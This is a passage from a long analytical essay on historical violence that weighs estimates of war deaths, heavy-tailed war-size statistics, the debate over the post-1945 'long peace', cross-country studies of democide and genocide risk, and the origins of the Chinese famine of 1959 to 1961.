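Errors in population estimates also affect the rates, especially for early centuries. Karnofsky's figures for the An Lushan rebellion imply that about 380 million people were alive at the time, but Cirillo and Taleb put the world's population at 240 million. Using their number raises the eighth century's rate from 38 to about 60. The two population estimates differ much less for the thirteenth century, so part of the apparent rise after 1200 may come from overestimating the earlier population.

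Missing records could create a false rise as well. In eleven of the seventeen centuries before 1200, White's list contains only two episodes, and the world surely had more wars than that. The list also ranks episodes by the number of deaths. A war that killed one person in a thousand would have killed 250,000 people when the world had 250 million, but 2.5 million in 1950, so it would be much more likely to make the list in 1950.

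Karnofsky doubts that historians have overlooked any disaster as large as the worst known ones, which seems right for Europe and Asia. To close the whole gap between the early and late centuries, smaller unlisted wars would have to add roughly 12 million deaths per century, equivalent to one war killing 250,000 people every two years. Missing wars probably explain some of the rise, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

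### Does chaos kill more than tyranny?

White concluded from his list that chaos is deadlier than tyranny, and Pinker quotes him on this. If White is right, Hobbes was right to fear the breakdown of government more than its abuse.

The table below sorts the largest episodes by kind to test this. It covers every episode that killed at least 0.8% of the world's people. Each episode's share is calculated from Karnofsky's rates for the centuries in which it was among the three deadliest. The totals add up shares from different centuries, so they are useful only for comparing the kinds.

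| Kind | Episodes and share of the world's people killed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of authority | Fall of the Ming 5.0%, An Lushan 3.4%, Xin dynasty 3.3%, fall of the western Roman Empire 2.0%, Taiping rebellion 1.6%, fall of the Yuan 1.6%, Three Kingdoms 1.3% | 18% |
| Conquest | Genghis Khan 8.8%, Timur 3.7%, conquest of the Americas 1.2% | 14% |
| Killing of subjects | Famines in British India 1.8%, Mao 1.6%, Roman gladiatorial games 1.0%, Stalin 0.8% | 5% |
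| Slave trades | Atlantic 2.9%, Middle Eastern 2.4% | 5% |
| War between states | Second World War 2.7%, Thirty Years' War 1.5% | 4% |

Collapses killed more than three times as many people as rulers killed among their own subjects, which supports White. But the order reverses if tyranny includes everything that powerful people do to those who can't resist them. Conquest, slave trading and the killing of subjects together come to 24%, compared with 18% for collapse.

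Several episodes also fit more than one kind. The Manchus conquered China as the Ming dynasty fell, and counting the deaths from that episode as conquest would raise conquest to 19% and lower collapse to 13%. The death toll for the Second World War includes the Holocaust, in which a government murdered its own citizens and the people of countries it had conquered.

The method may exaggerate the deaths from chaos. When a government collapses, its officials stop counting people properly, and historians can mistake the uncounted for the dead. White corrected for this in his estimate for the An Lushan rebellion, but the Ming estimate also relies on census records.

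Six of the seven collapses happened in China, where a single government ruled a large part of humanity. A small kingdom's collapse could never kill 1% of the world's people, and people who never had a state can't suffer the collapse of one. So these deaths are partly a result of building such large states. That is a reason to count them in the break-even condition against the gains from having a ruler, along with the people the ruler kills.

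White's claim is weakest for the twentieth century, when governments were strongest. The century's three deadliest episodes were the Second World War and the regimes of Mao and Stalin, each of which killed far more people than any collapse of authority in that period.

### Why a few wars account for most of the deaths

War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most wars are small but the largest are so much larger that they account for most of any total. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

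The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described the pattern in the 1940s. He found that the chance of a war killing x people was proportional to x^−α, where α is a constant that researchers estimate from the data. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The chance that such a war reaches a given size or more then falls in proportion to x^−0.53. Since 10^−0.53 ≈ 0.3, only three wars in ten grow to ten times the minimum size. For the 51 wars in his sample that are large enough, the formula predicts:

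| Battle deaths, at least | Expected number of wars |
|---|---|
| 7,061 | 51 |
| 70,610 | 15 |
| 706,100 | 4.4 |
| 7,061,000 | 1.3 |

The wars in each row of the table are ten times as large as those in the row above, but there are 30% as many of them. Each row therefore accounts for about three times as many deaths as the row above, and one or two very large wars account for most of the total.

Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a similar pattern with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few thousand people at random would almost certainly get far too low an average. Similarly, a historian who studies a few quiet decades is likely to underestimate the danger of war.

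Other datasets give similar exponents. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports 1.54, 1.63 and 1.64 for three datasets of war deaths. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, and their result is equivalent to an exponent of about 1.67.

When α is below 2, the formula has no finite average, because ever larger wars keep pushing the average up. Real wars can't kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb built that limit into their model. They scaled every toll to the present world population and looked at conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people. The average toll in the historical record was 18 million, but their model's expected toll was 37 million. If they are right, the average from two thousand years of records is about half the true average.

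### Is the peace since 1945 luck?

No war since 1945 has come close to the world wars in deaths, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986. Pinker thinks the world really has become less warlike, though he accepts that war deaths are heavy-tailed and that a war killing a billion people is "not astronomically unlikely".

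Cirillo and Taleb argue that the peace since 1945 is too short to prove that anything has changed. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, there is a 47% chance that 70 years will pass without one. But Cirillo and Taleb tested whether one random process could fit the whole period, not whether something changed in 1945. One process could fit two thousand years of wars well even if there had been a real change in the last seventy.

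Clauset tested whether the long peace could be due to chance, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by size. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories by keeping the dates of all 95 wars and giving each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. The underlying risk never changed in these simulations, yet 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

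This test is strict because it counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in the 181 years. A simpler test looks only at the period after 1940. At the earlier rate, we would expect about ten large wars in those 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is only about 5%. But this test overstates how surprising the peace is, because we chose the starting date after seeing that the worst run of wars had just begun to end. The right answer depends on whether, before looking at the numbers, there was a good reason to expect a change around 1945, such as nuclear weapons or the United Nations.

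In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that countries have started international wars more often over the past two centuries, according to a review in Law & Liberty. He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that any apparent decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are could be luck, and that the process of escalation behind the world wars hasn't changed. A review on the Peace Research Institute Oslo's website finds him persuasive on how often wars start but weak on their size. Braumoeller compared the exponents for war size before and after the Second World War and couldn't show that they differed, but with so few large wars in each period, a real difference would be easy to miss.

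### Studies that find a real change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen's *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020) analysed 95 wars from the same database as Clauset's, but included wars of every size, not just the largest. It estimated the date of change from the data rather than choosing one in advance, and found that the pattern most likely changed in 1950. The date is uncertain. Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that an earlier analysis of his had pointed to 1965.

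Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, argue that the database behind most of these studies makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For years before 1920, it counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no such wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European empires were conquering much of both. They instead use a newer collection of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011.

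Between 1800 and 1950, about 1.34 new wars began each year. At that rate, there should have been 82 in the next 61 years, but there were only 49. If the rate had stayed the same, the probability of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000. This is good evidence that conventional wars have become rarer.

The evidence is much weaker for the largest wars, which matter most for the total. Ten wars between 1800 and 1950 each killed more than 100,000 soldiers. At that rate, we should expect four in the following 61 years, and there were four. Spagat and colleagues point out that with so few cases, their test would probably miss even a substantial fall in the rate of such wars.

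Wars have become less deadly relative to the number of people alive. By Spagat and colleagues' figures, soldiers died in battle at more than twice the rate per person in the nineteenth century as they have since 1950, so the decline isn't just a recovery from the world wars. Clauset objects to dividing by world population, because population growth in Canada can make a war in Yemen seem smaller even if just as many people die in it. His objection is fair if we want to know whether humans have become more peaceful, but deaths per person is the right measure of whether people are safer, whatever made the rate fall.

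Better medicine explains some of the fall in battle deaths. But battle deaths leave out soldiers who died of disease, and in every war before the Second World War, disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did. Including deaths from disease would make the fall larger.

These studies also leave out civilians whom governments killed away from the battlefield. The famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward happened during the long peace, so the peace does not show that governments had become safe for their own subjects.

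There are reasons besides the list of wars to think something changed. Spagat and colleagues cite historians who argue that the Korean War taught the superpowers to limit their wars and manage their rivalry. Rutar finds strong evidence that democracies almost never fight each other, and there are many more democracies now. The evidence on trade is mixed. Of 25 studies in one review, 13 found that trade reduces war, three that it increases war, and nine that it has no clear effect. Neither democracy nor trade can explain why the Soviet Union and the West kept the peace, since their political systems were different and their economies were fairly separate.

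### How long would the peace have to last?

Clauset estimated that the pattern since 1945 would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. If there were no large wars at all, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter.

Luck takes even longer to rule out as the reason there hasn't been another war the size of the Second World War. In his model, such a war happens about once every 161 years, so the chance of going N years without one is roughly e^(−N/161). That chance is 60% for the 81 years since 1945, and it drops below 5%, the usual standard for ruling out luck, only after about 480 years.

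Luck could explain the peace since 1945, but that isn't evidence that the risk has stayed the same. If the rate had halved after 1945, the chance of 81 years without such a war would be 78%. That is only about 1.3 times the chance if the rate had not changed. Anyone who was confident of either view in 1945 has little reason to change their mind because of the peace alone.

Long periods of peace have also ended in major wars. According to Rutar, the European great powers avoided war with each other from 1815 to 1853 and again from 1871 to 1914. The fifteen-year average of deaths from conflict worldwide peaked at 29 per 100,000 people per year in the second half of the nineteenth century and at 175 in the first half of the twentieth.

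Escalation helps explain how a war can become so large. Clauset and colleagues examined how battle deaths changed from year to year in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. They found that a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states showed no such limit, so the danger of another giant war comes mainly from states fighting each other. Since 1946, the average war between states has killed 93,000 people in battle, and the average civil war 21,000, but there have been five times as many civil wars, so the two kinds have killed roughly similar numbers in total.

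### Conflict deaths now

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counted about 245,000 deaths from organised violence in 2025, or about 3 per 100,000 people. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, calls 2025 the third most violent year since the end of the Cold War, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the war in Sudan and Israel's bombardment of Gaza.

Uppsala divides these deaths into three categories, as DW explains. Conflicts involving at least one state killed about 153,000 people. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013 (Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*). That leaves about 77,000 civilians killed in deliberate attacks, including the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

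There were 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, six more than in any earlier year since 1946. Eight of them were between states, twice as many as the year before and also a record. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that deaths were the highest since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. This seems to be a mistake, because a chart of Uppsala's data by Dror Poleg shows that deaths peaked at about 317,000 in 2022.

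The death rate is still low by historical standards. The 153,000 deaths in state conflicts come to about 1.9 per 100,000, whereas Rutar's fifteen-year average reached 17.5 in the second half of the twentieth century. These numbers aren't comparable with Karnofsky's 81, because Uppsala doesn't count people who die of hunger or disease as a result of war. But the recent increase in wars between states is worrying, because there is no apparent limit on how far those wars can escalate.

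### What nuclear weapons do to the expected toll

Cirillo and Taleb point out that ancient wars could not spread worldwide, while modern weapons could kill everyone. No historical average includes a nuclear war between great powers, so the expected toll of future wars depends on a probability nobody knows.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that kills one billion of the world's eight billion people. The expected toll is then a million deaths a year, or 12.5 per 100,000 people, which is four times the death rate from all organised violence in 2025. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is 125 per 100,000, almost exactly Thomson and Halstead's median for foragers. Eighty years without such a war would be unsurprising in both cases, with a probability of 92% in the first and 45% in the second.

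Nuclear weapons may also have made great-power war less likely by making it suicidal. Rutar thinks they probably helped keep the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. But they reduce the expected death toll only if they make war rarer by a larger factor than they make it deadlier. The Second World War killed about 2.9% of the world's people. If a war that deadly would happen every 161 years without nuclear weapons, a nuclear war that killed 12.5% would have to happen less than once every 700 years for the expected toll to fall.

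## Cross-country statistics on state strength and killing by governments

To learn what kind of government kills its people, political scientists have compared governments that did with governments that didn't. A list of the deadliest wars and atrocities can't show this, because it leaves out the second group.

### Rummel's count

Rudolph Rummel coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents, including deaths in some deliberate famines. In *Death by Government* (1994), he used almost 8,200 estimates from over a thousand sources and concluded that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987.

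For each government, he gathered the lowest and highest published figures for each type of killing, such as executions and deaths in prison, including figures from the government's propagandists and its enemies. He assumed that the true total lay between the sum of the lowest figures and the sum of the highest, then used his judgement to choose a number in that range. For communist China, the sums were 6 million and 103 million, and he chose 35 million. He told readers that his totals were almost certainly wrong and suggested only an order of magnitude.

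Rummel later put the total for the whole century at 262 million. He had at first excluded the deaths in Mao's famine of 1958–1962, but came to see them as intentional and added 38 million. He also added 50 million deaths in colonies, where he had previously counted 870,000. These two changes account for a third of the new total.

He estimated that governments killed about six times as many people as died in combat, which implies about 44 million combat deaths, close to the 40 million in Pinker's datasets. Dividing his 262 million government killings by 100 years and Karnofsky's population of 2.5 billion gives 105 deaths per 100,000 people per year. Adding about 17 for combat and Thomson and Halstead's allowance of 15 for murder brings the total to 137, slightly above their median of 124 for foragers. Without these two additions, the rate is below that median, so they determine whether the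 twentieth century appears more or less dangerous than life as a forager.

### Does unchecked power predict killing?

Rummel summed up his theory as "power kills, absolute power kills absolutely". He tested it in *Statistics of Democide* (1997) on 214 governments, made up of all 141 that he held responsible for democide and 73 others that he chose for variety. He scored each on an 18-point scale that combined how undemocratic it was with how thoroughly it controlled the rest of society, including churches and businesses. The correlation between a government's score and the number of its own people it killed was 0.50, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

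A separate measure of the centralisation of political power predicted killing less well. Saudi Arabia can score higher on it than the Soviet Union, which had a legislature, though a largely powerless one. But the Soviet government controlled far more of people's lives. Rummel's result is therefore about unchecked rulers who also command a great deal of collective power.

The political scientist Barbara Harff objected that Rummel's numbers nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses. She had herself first accepted a range of 1.9 to 3 million deaths for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, but lowered it after seeing a demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Rummel's figure was 2 million.

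In *Statistics of Democide*, even the highest estimate of the total killed by democracies is below the lowest estimate for authoritarian governments, and the highest estimate for authoritarian governments is below the lowest for totalitarian ones. These totals depend heavily on a few enormous cases, but the pattern also appears when every government is counted equally. Of the least powerful governments on Rummel's scale, 15 killed fewer than 1,000 of their own people, compared with one of the most powerful.

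The test has other weaknesses. The people who rated how totalitarian each government was usually knew whether it had killed millions, which could have influenced their ratings. Rummel included every government that killed but only some of those that didn't, so his sample can't show how likely a given government is to kill. He also acknowledged that he had not yet allowed for wars, rebellions or ethnic divisions.

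Harff wrote that, as far as she knew, Rummel had never tested his thesis. He had, but her main objection is a good one. She argued that power makes mass killing possible, but something else has to make a ruler want it. Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan are among the world's most authoritarian states, yet she put Saudi Arabia's executions only in the hundreds and called Uzbekistan similar.

*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly 2006) found that massacres between 1820 and 1998 were less likely at very high levels of democracy. But their likelihood did not fall steadily as democracy increased, so a step towards democracy does not necessarily make people safer.

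### Which crises lead to genocide

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, asked a narrower question than Rummel: when a country is already in crisis, what makes its rulers try to destroy a whole group? She examined 126 crises that began between 1955 and 1997, each involving an ethnic war, a revolutionary war or the collapse of a regime. In 35 of them, a government or a rival authority committed genocide or politicide.

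Six conditions in the year before helped to distinguish these 35 crises from the other 91.

| Condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.40 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.58 |
| Rulers mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Rulers with an exclusionary ideology | 2.55 |
| Much political upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

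An exclusionary ideology is a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. (Harff's main table gives 3.50 for autocracy, but her coefficient works out at 3.40.)

An odds ratio is the number by which a condition multiplies the odds of an event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a crisis with none of the six conditions, the chance of genocide or politicide is 2.8%, so the odds are 0.028/0.972 ≈ 0.029. Autocracy alone multiplies the odds by 3.4, which raises the chance to about 9%. All six conditions together multiply the odds by 330, to about 9.5, which raises the chance to 90% (95% confidence interval 66% to 98%).

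Ethnic diversity made no difference by itself. Poverty, which Harff measured by infant mortality, made crises more likely but didn't affect which of them led to mass killing.

### What the model can and can't predict

Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide (74%) and 66 of the 91 that didn't (73%). Of the 51 crises it predicted would lead to genocide or politicide, 25 did not. Harff tested the model on the same crises used to estimate it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

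If one of 25 countries at war were about to commit genocide, the model, with the same error rates, would have a 74% chance of flagging that country and would also wrongly flag six or seven others. With that many false alarms, the model is useful for deciding where to send diplomats but is a poor basis for sending an army.

Harff argued that five of the model's nine misses came from problems with dates, and that counting them as successes would raise the 74% to 89%. For example, the model treated Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972 as democracies because they had been democracies the year before. But correcting only the misses can only improve the score. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines each ended democracy before the killing began, so these two cases also show that limits on a ruler offer little protection if someone can remove them within a few months.

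The model is better at showing where killing might happen than when. In a list of 25 countries with armed conflicts in 2001, Harff recorded Burma as meeting five of the six conditions and named the Muslims of its Arakan region among the possible victims. In 2017, Burma's army killed thousands of Rohingya, Muslims from that region.

The model also leaves out the chance that a crisis will start. Harff reports that partial democracies, especially poor ones, fall into crisis more often than autocracies. If an autocracy had a 2% chance of a crisis each year and a 30% chance that the crisis led to mass killing, its yearly risk of mass killing would be 0.6%. A partial democracy with a 6% chance of a crisis each year and a 12% chance that the crisis led to mass killing would have a higher yearly risk, 0.72%, although it would be much less likely to respond to a crisis by killing.

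Harff's model leaves out some of the worst killing. She estimates that nearly 50 genocides and politicides since the Second World War killed between 12 and 22 million people. Her list includes China's killings in Tibet and the Cultural Revolution but not Mao's famine, which by Rummel's estimate killed more people than all the listed episodes combined. We can therefore learn very little from her results about what a secure government might do to its people through disastrous policies.

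### Security forces and executive constraints

Early studies gave conflicting results on whether a government's armed strength made genocide more likely. Colaresi and Carey (2008) suggest in *To Kill or to Protect* that this was because armed strength has two opposite effects. A state needs soldiers and police to survive and to protect its people, but a ruler can also use them to destroy part of the population and stay in power.

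Colaresi and Carey expected that whether a ruler uses security forces to kill people or protect them would depend on executive constraints, meaning courts, legislatures and other bodies that can stop him from acting alone. They tested this on cases of state failure, some of which led to genocide. As they expected, more soldiers and police made genocide more likely under an unconstrained ruler but were more likely to protect people under a constrained one. This difference held up in different versions of the analysis.

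Such an effect could have gone unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the security forces cuts the risk of genocide from 20% to 10% under constrained rulers but raises it from 20% to 30% under unconstrained ones. If there are equal numbers of constrained and unconstrained rulers, the average risk stays at 20%. A researcher who ignored constraints would conclude that the size of the security forces made no difference.

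This is some of the most direct evidence for Locke's side of his argument with Hobbes. Dividing a ruler's power seems to make the same soldiers less dangerous, whereas Hobbes thought it would weaken the protection the ruler provides. But the test covers only countries already in crisis, so it misses any crises that strong security forces prevented, whether or not the ruler's power was divided. A ruler who already intends to kill may also recruit more police and dismiss the judges first, in which case these changes would be signs of his plan as well as causes of the killing.

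Gates and Aydin studied which part of democracy protects people. They combined Harff's and Rummel's lists of mass killings with a measure of constraints on leaders based on "veto players", the people and institutions whose agreement a leader needs to change policy. Leaders with tighter constraints were less likely to target civilians. Wide political participation and open competition for the top job made no measurable difference.

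This suggests that elections do little to prevent mass killing unless other institutions can block the winner. The evidence on participation is less settled, because their 2008 paper linked participation without such limits to more mass killing. Any mistakes in Rummel's and Harff's lists also carry over into their results.

### Stronger armies in civil wars

More recent data show a similar pattern for killings on a smaller scale. In *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, Chae (2025) examined conflicts between 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. Chae measured military capacity by the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier, and looked at whether government forces deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a given year.

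On average, military capacity seemed to have no effect. When Chae allowed the effect to vary with the type of government, a moderately stronger army (one standard deviation above average) raised the chance of such killings by 28 percentage points in a full autocracy and by 10 points in a country halfway between autocracy and democracy, but lowered it by 9 points in a full democracy.

The danger under autocrats is better established than the benefit under democrats. When Chae used a human rights score based on Amnesty International's reports, a stronger army made the score much worse in full autocracies but hardly changed it in full democracies.

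Chae's explanation for this pattern is that voters, courts and legislatures can punish a democratic leader for killing citizens, but are much less likely to do so when the victims belong to a group with no share of power. Consistent with this, a stronger army raised the chance of killings by 16 points when the rebels represented an excluded ethnic group, and lowered it by 6 points when they represented groups that weren't excluded.

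In 2009, for example, Sri Lanka had an elected government and spent about $151,000 per soldier, compared with $2,000 in Somalia. Its forces still shelled areas full of civilians from the Tamil minority, killing or wounding 430 of them on 9 and 10 May alone. Somali government troops also killed civilians, and observers blamed those killings on the government's weakness.

Bureaucratic capacity, a government's ability to administer the country, had no overall effect on killings by government forces. It may have reduced killings that didn't target an ethnic group, perhaps because better-run governments have more control over their soldiers. The study uses yearly totals for whole countries, so it can't show whether better-equipped units did the killing.

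### Does state failure cause genocide or prevent it?

*State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered* (Uzonyi 2023) found that state failure makes both genocide and politicide less likely. A government that wants to destroy a group has to identify its members, give orders and supply the killers, which is difficult once its institutions have collapsed. Lesotho in 1998 and the Solomon Islands from 2000 to 2002 had state failures but no genocide. Many researchers, however, regard state failure as almost a requirement for genocide. In Harff's data, 36 of the 37 genocides and politicides began during or just after a political crisis.

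Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers define "state failure". Harff counted civil wars and violent changes of regime as state failures, even if the government still had a working army and bureaucracy. Uzonyi counted only the complete collapse of central authority, and chose a measure that didn't use violence as evidence of collapse. Both results could be right if the most dangerous government is one that faces a serious threat but can still organise a killing campaign.

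Causation can also run in reverse, because a genocide may provoke a rebellion or foreign invasion that destroys the state. A simple comparison would then make state failure look like a cause of genocide. Uzonyi used a statistical model that estimates state failure and genocide together, covering every country in every year since 1946. This is a better design than looking only at crises, but separating cause from effect still depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

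Uzonyi's result covers only killings by governments, so it also doesn't mean that people are safer without a government. Uzonyi accepts that a collapse may give rebels and others more opportunity to kill.

Militias make it harder to classify a state as weak or strong. Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, notes that researchers who blame genocide on powerful states tend to recommend shrinking those states' armies and police. But no state has ever had a complete monopoly on force, and governments often arm militias to kill for them. A government with a small army may still be able to organise a massacre by using militias, so counting soldiers can underestimate the danger.

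### Leaders' aims and their rivals

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino explains mass killing more by leaders' goals than by their type of government. According to van der Maat's summary in *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020), Valentino thinks some leaders kill civilians to deprive guerrillas of support, while others want to exterminate groups they see as a threat to the society they hope to build. Harff similarly attributes the largest death tolls, including those under Stalin, Mao and Hitler, to leaders who were trying to put an ideology into practice.

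This helps explain why Saudi Arabia's rulers and the Khmer Rouge behaved so differently even though neither faced limits. But as with Olson's theory, researchers can test this explanation only if they can tell what leaders want without looking at whom they killed. Harff's classification of ideologies partly meets this condition, since it includes governments such as East Germany's that never committed genocide.

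Van der Maat doubts that ideology alone explains mass violence, because ideology can't account for the timing. In about 40% of cases, the victims lived in areas the government securely controlled, and the killing often came when the leader faced dangerous rivals within the regime. We would expect a leader who wanted only to achieve a vision of society, and to survive to see it, to deal with those rivals first.

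In van der Maat's theory, leaders use mass killing to defeat rivals within the regime. A leader who can't safely arrest a powerful general orders violence against an outside group instead. Local officials then have to help or refuse, which reveals whose side they are on. Those who help become the leader's supporters, and those who refuse are dismissed or killed. Once the general has lost his local supporters, the leader can remove him with less risk of a coup.

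To test this, van der Maat looked at mass violence between 1950 and 2004 that killed at least 10,000 people a year, leaving out campaigns against guerrillas. Such violence began only 12 times, six of them in years with coups, attempted coups or rumours of coups.

| | Country-years | Times mass violence began | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of rivalry | 292 | 6 | 2.05% |
| No signs of rivalry | 2,272 | 6 | 0.26% |

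Mass violence was therefore about eight times as likely to begin when there were signs of rivalry. But this ratio rests on only 12 cases, and it would fall to about four if two of the six cases in the first row belonged in the second. Signs of rivalry are also a poor warning by themselves, since about 98% of the years with them passed without mass violence.

Sometimes a policy that kills many people also creates a rival to the leader. Mao purged General Peng Dehuai in 1959, after Peng had criticised the Great Leap Forward, which had begun the year before. Van der Maat reduces this problem by checking that the signs of rivalry came before the violence, but private opposition to a planned policy could still have caused some of those signs.

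If the theory is right, Rummel's slogan needs a qualification. Leaders may be most dangerous while they are still seeking absolute power, because the rivals who could stop them also give them a reason to kill.

### Killing in other countries

Limits on rulers mainly protect the people who can use those limits. In *Statistics of Democide*, Rummel found that a government's killing of foreigners was largely unrelated to how democratic it was. One of his examples is Britain's bombing of German workers' homes in the Second World War, which the government described as attacks on military targets. He thought secrecy and official lies could free even a democracy's commanders from the usual checks in wartime.

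In *Death by Government*, Rummel nevertheless argued that democracies are the least violent governments abroad, because they suffer far fewer deaths in war. But like Pinker's figure for American war deaths, this measure leaves out the foreigners a country kills.

Colonial killing also weakens the contrast between democracies and other governments. After testing his theory, Rummel added 50 million colonial deaths to his count. Several colonial powers, including Britain and France, had elected governments at home during much of the period those deaths cover. Harff's list leaves out killings in Angola in 1961–62 because Angola was still a colony. She points out that white majorities in nineteenth-century Australia and the United States had democratic institutions while indigenous peoples were being destroyed.

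A possible reason, based on Chae's argument about political consequences, is that leaders have less to lose by killing foreigners and colonial subjects, who usually can't vote against a government or sue it. Evidence that democracies rarely massacre their own citizens therefore can't show whether a powerful democracy makes the world as a whole safer.

### Do stronger states have fewer murders?

These studies of genocide don't measure how many private killings a strong state prevents. In *Are Strong States Key to Reducing Violence?*, Murphy (2016) used homicide rates in poorer countries to test Pinker's claim that strong states reduce violence. Murphy measured the strength of government using Polity IV (a score for democracy and autocracy), the Worldwide Governance Indicators, and government consumption as a share of the economy, and reports that the data do not support Pinker's claim.

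This is a weak test of the Leviathan hypothesis. Polity IV measures who holds power and under what limits, not whether the police can catch a murderer. A government can also spend heavily on salaries or subsidies and still have hardly any presence in some areas. And every country in the study already had a state, while Pinker's main comparison is with people who had none. The result does count against the idea that poor countries can reduce murder just by having bigger governments, which fits the limited success of Medellín's experiment.

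### The latest forecast

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum regularly publishes forecasts of mass killing. Its Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2025-26* (2025) ranks countries by the chance that a government or another group will begin a new mass killing. According to The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*, the December 2025 edition covered 168 countries and ranked India fourth, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, the highest of any country not already experiencing one.

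The project counts an episode as a mass killing if an armed group kills at least 1,000 non-combatants within a year because of their group identity. Because the threshold is the same for every country, large countries are more likely to reach it. A thousand deaths would be about 0.07 per 100,000 people in India, which has over 1.4 billion people, and about 43 per 100,000 in Lesotho, which has about 2.3 million. India's high rank therefore doesn't mean that the average Indian is in more danger than people in lower-ranked countries.

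A single year also cannot show whether the forecasts are accurate. Even for India, the forecast put the chance of no new mass killing at 92.5%. If 20 countries each had a 5% risk, we would expect one new mass killing among them, but there would be a 36% chance of none. The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* describes the results as a starting point for further analysis. A country's rank can help researchers decide where to look more closely, but they still need to find out what its leaders intend and who could stop them.

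## Case histories of mass killing and of places that avoided it

Case histories can show who knew that people were dying, when they knew, and who could still have stopped it. A cross-country study might give a government only one score a year, which hides the order in which its leaders made decisions. But case histories can mislead if they cover only genocides, because most wars and upheavals happen without mass killing, as Leader Maynard points out in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022). The cases below therefore include places that faced similar dangers but avoided mass killing.

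### How the Chinese famine happened

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the Chinese countryside from 1959 to 1961. China was not fighting a major war, and its rulers needed the farmers, who fed the cities, grew grain for export and had been the Communist Party's main supporters.

By the late 1950s, the government controlled how people grew, stored and ate food. Farmers could not store their own grain, sell it or move away, and they ate in communal kitchens. If the government took too much grain, they had no other source of food.

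The government had already taught its officials to keep quiet. In 1957 Mao Zedong invited criticism of the party, received far more than he expected, and turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. The party labelled nearly half a million people as rightists, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). In 83 counties with usable records, government officials made up an average of 60% of those labelled. Criticising the state's grain collection was one of the main reasons for the label.

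As early as April 1958, telephone reports to the party leadership described severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions, with 1.3 million people lacking food in Anhui alone. Bernstein (2013), reviewing the archive collection *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, notes that the leadership blamed local officials in its summary for missing the problem. The summary did not mention the obvious cause, which was that the campaign against rightists had pushed those officials to collect as much grain as they could.

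In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output very quickly, and officials competed to announce record harvests. They overstated national grain output by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. These lies were dangerous because the state demanded 80 to 90% of any reported surplus. Suppose a village grows 100 tons of grain and needs 80. If its leader reports the true harvest, the state takes 85% of the 20-ton surplus, or 17 tons, and the village keeps 83. If the leader reports 150 tons, the state takes 85% of an imaginary 70-ton surplus, or about 60 tons, and the village keeps about 40, half of what it needs.

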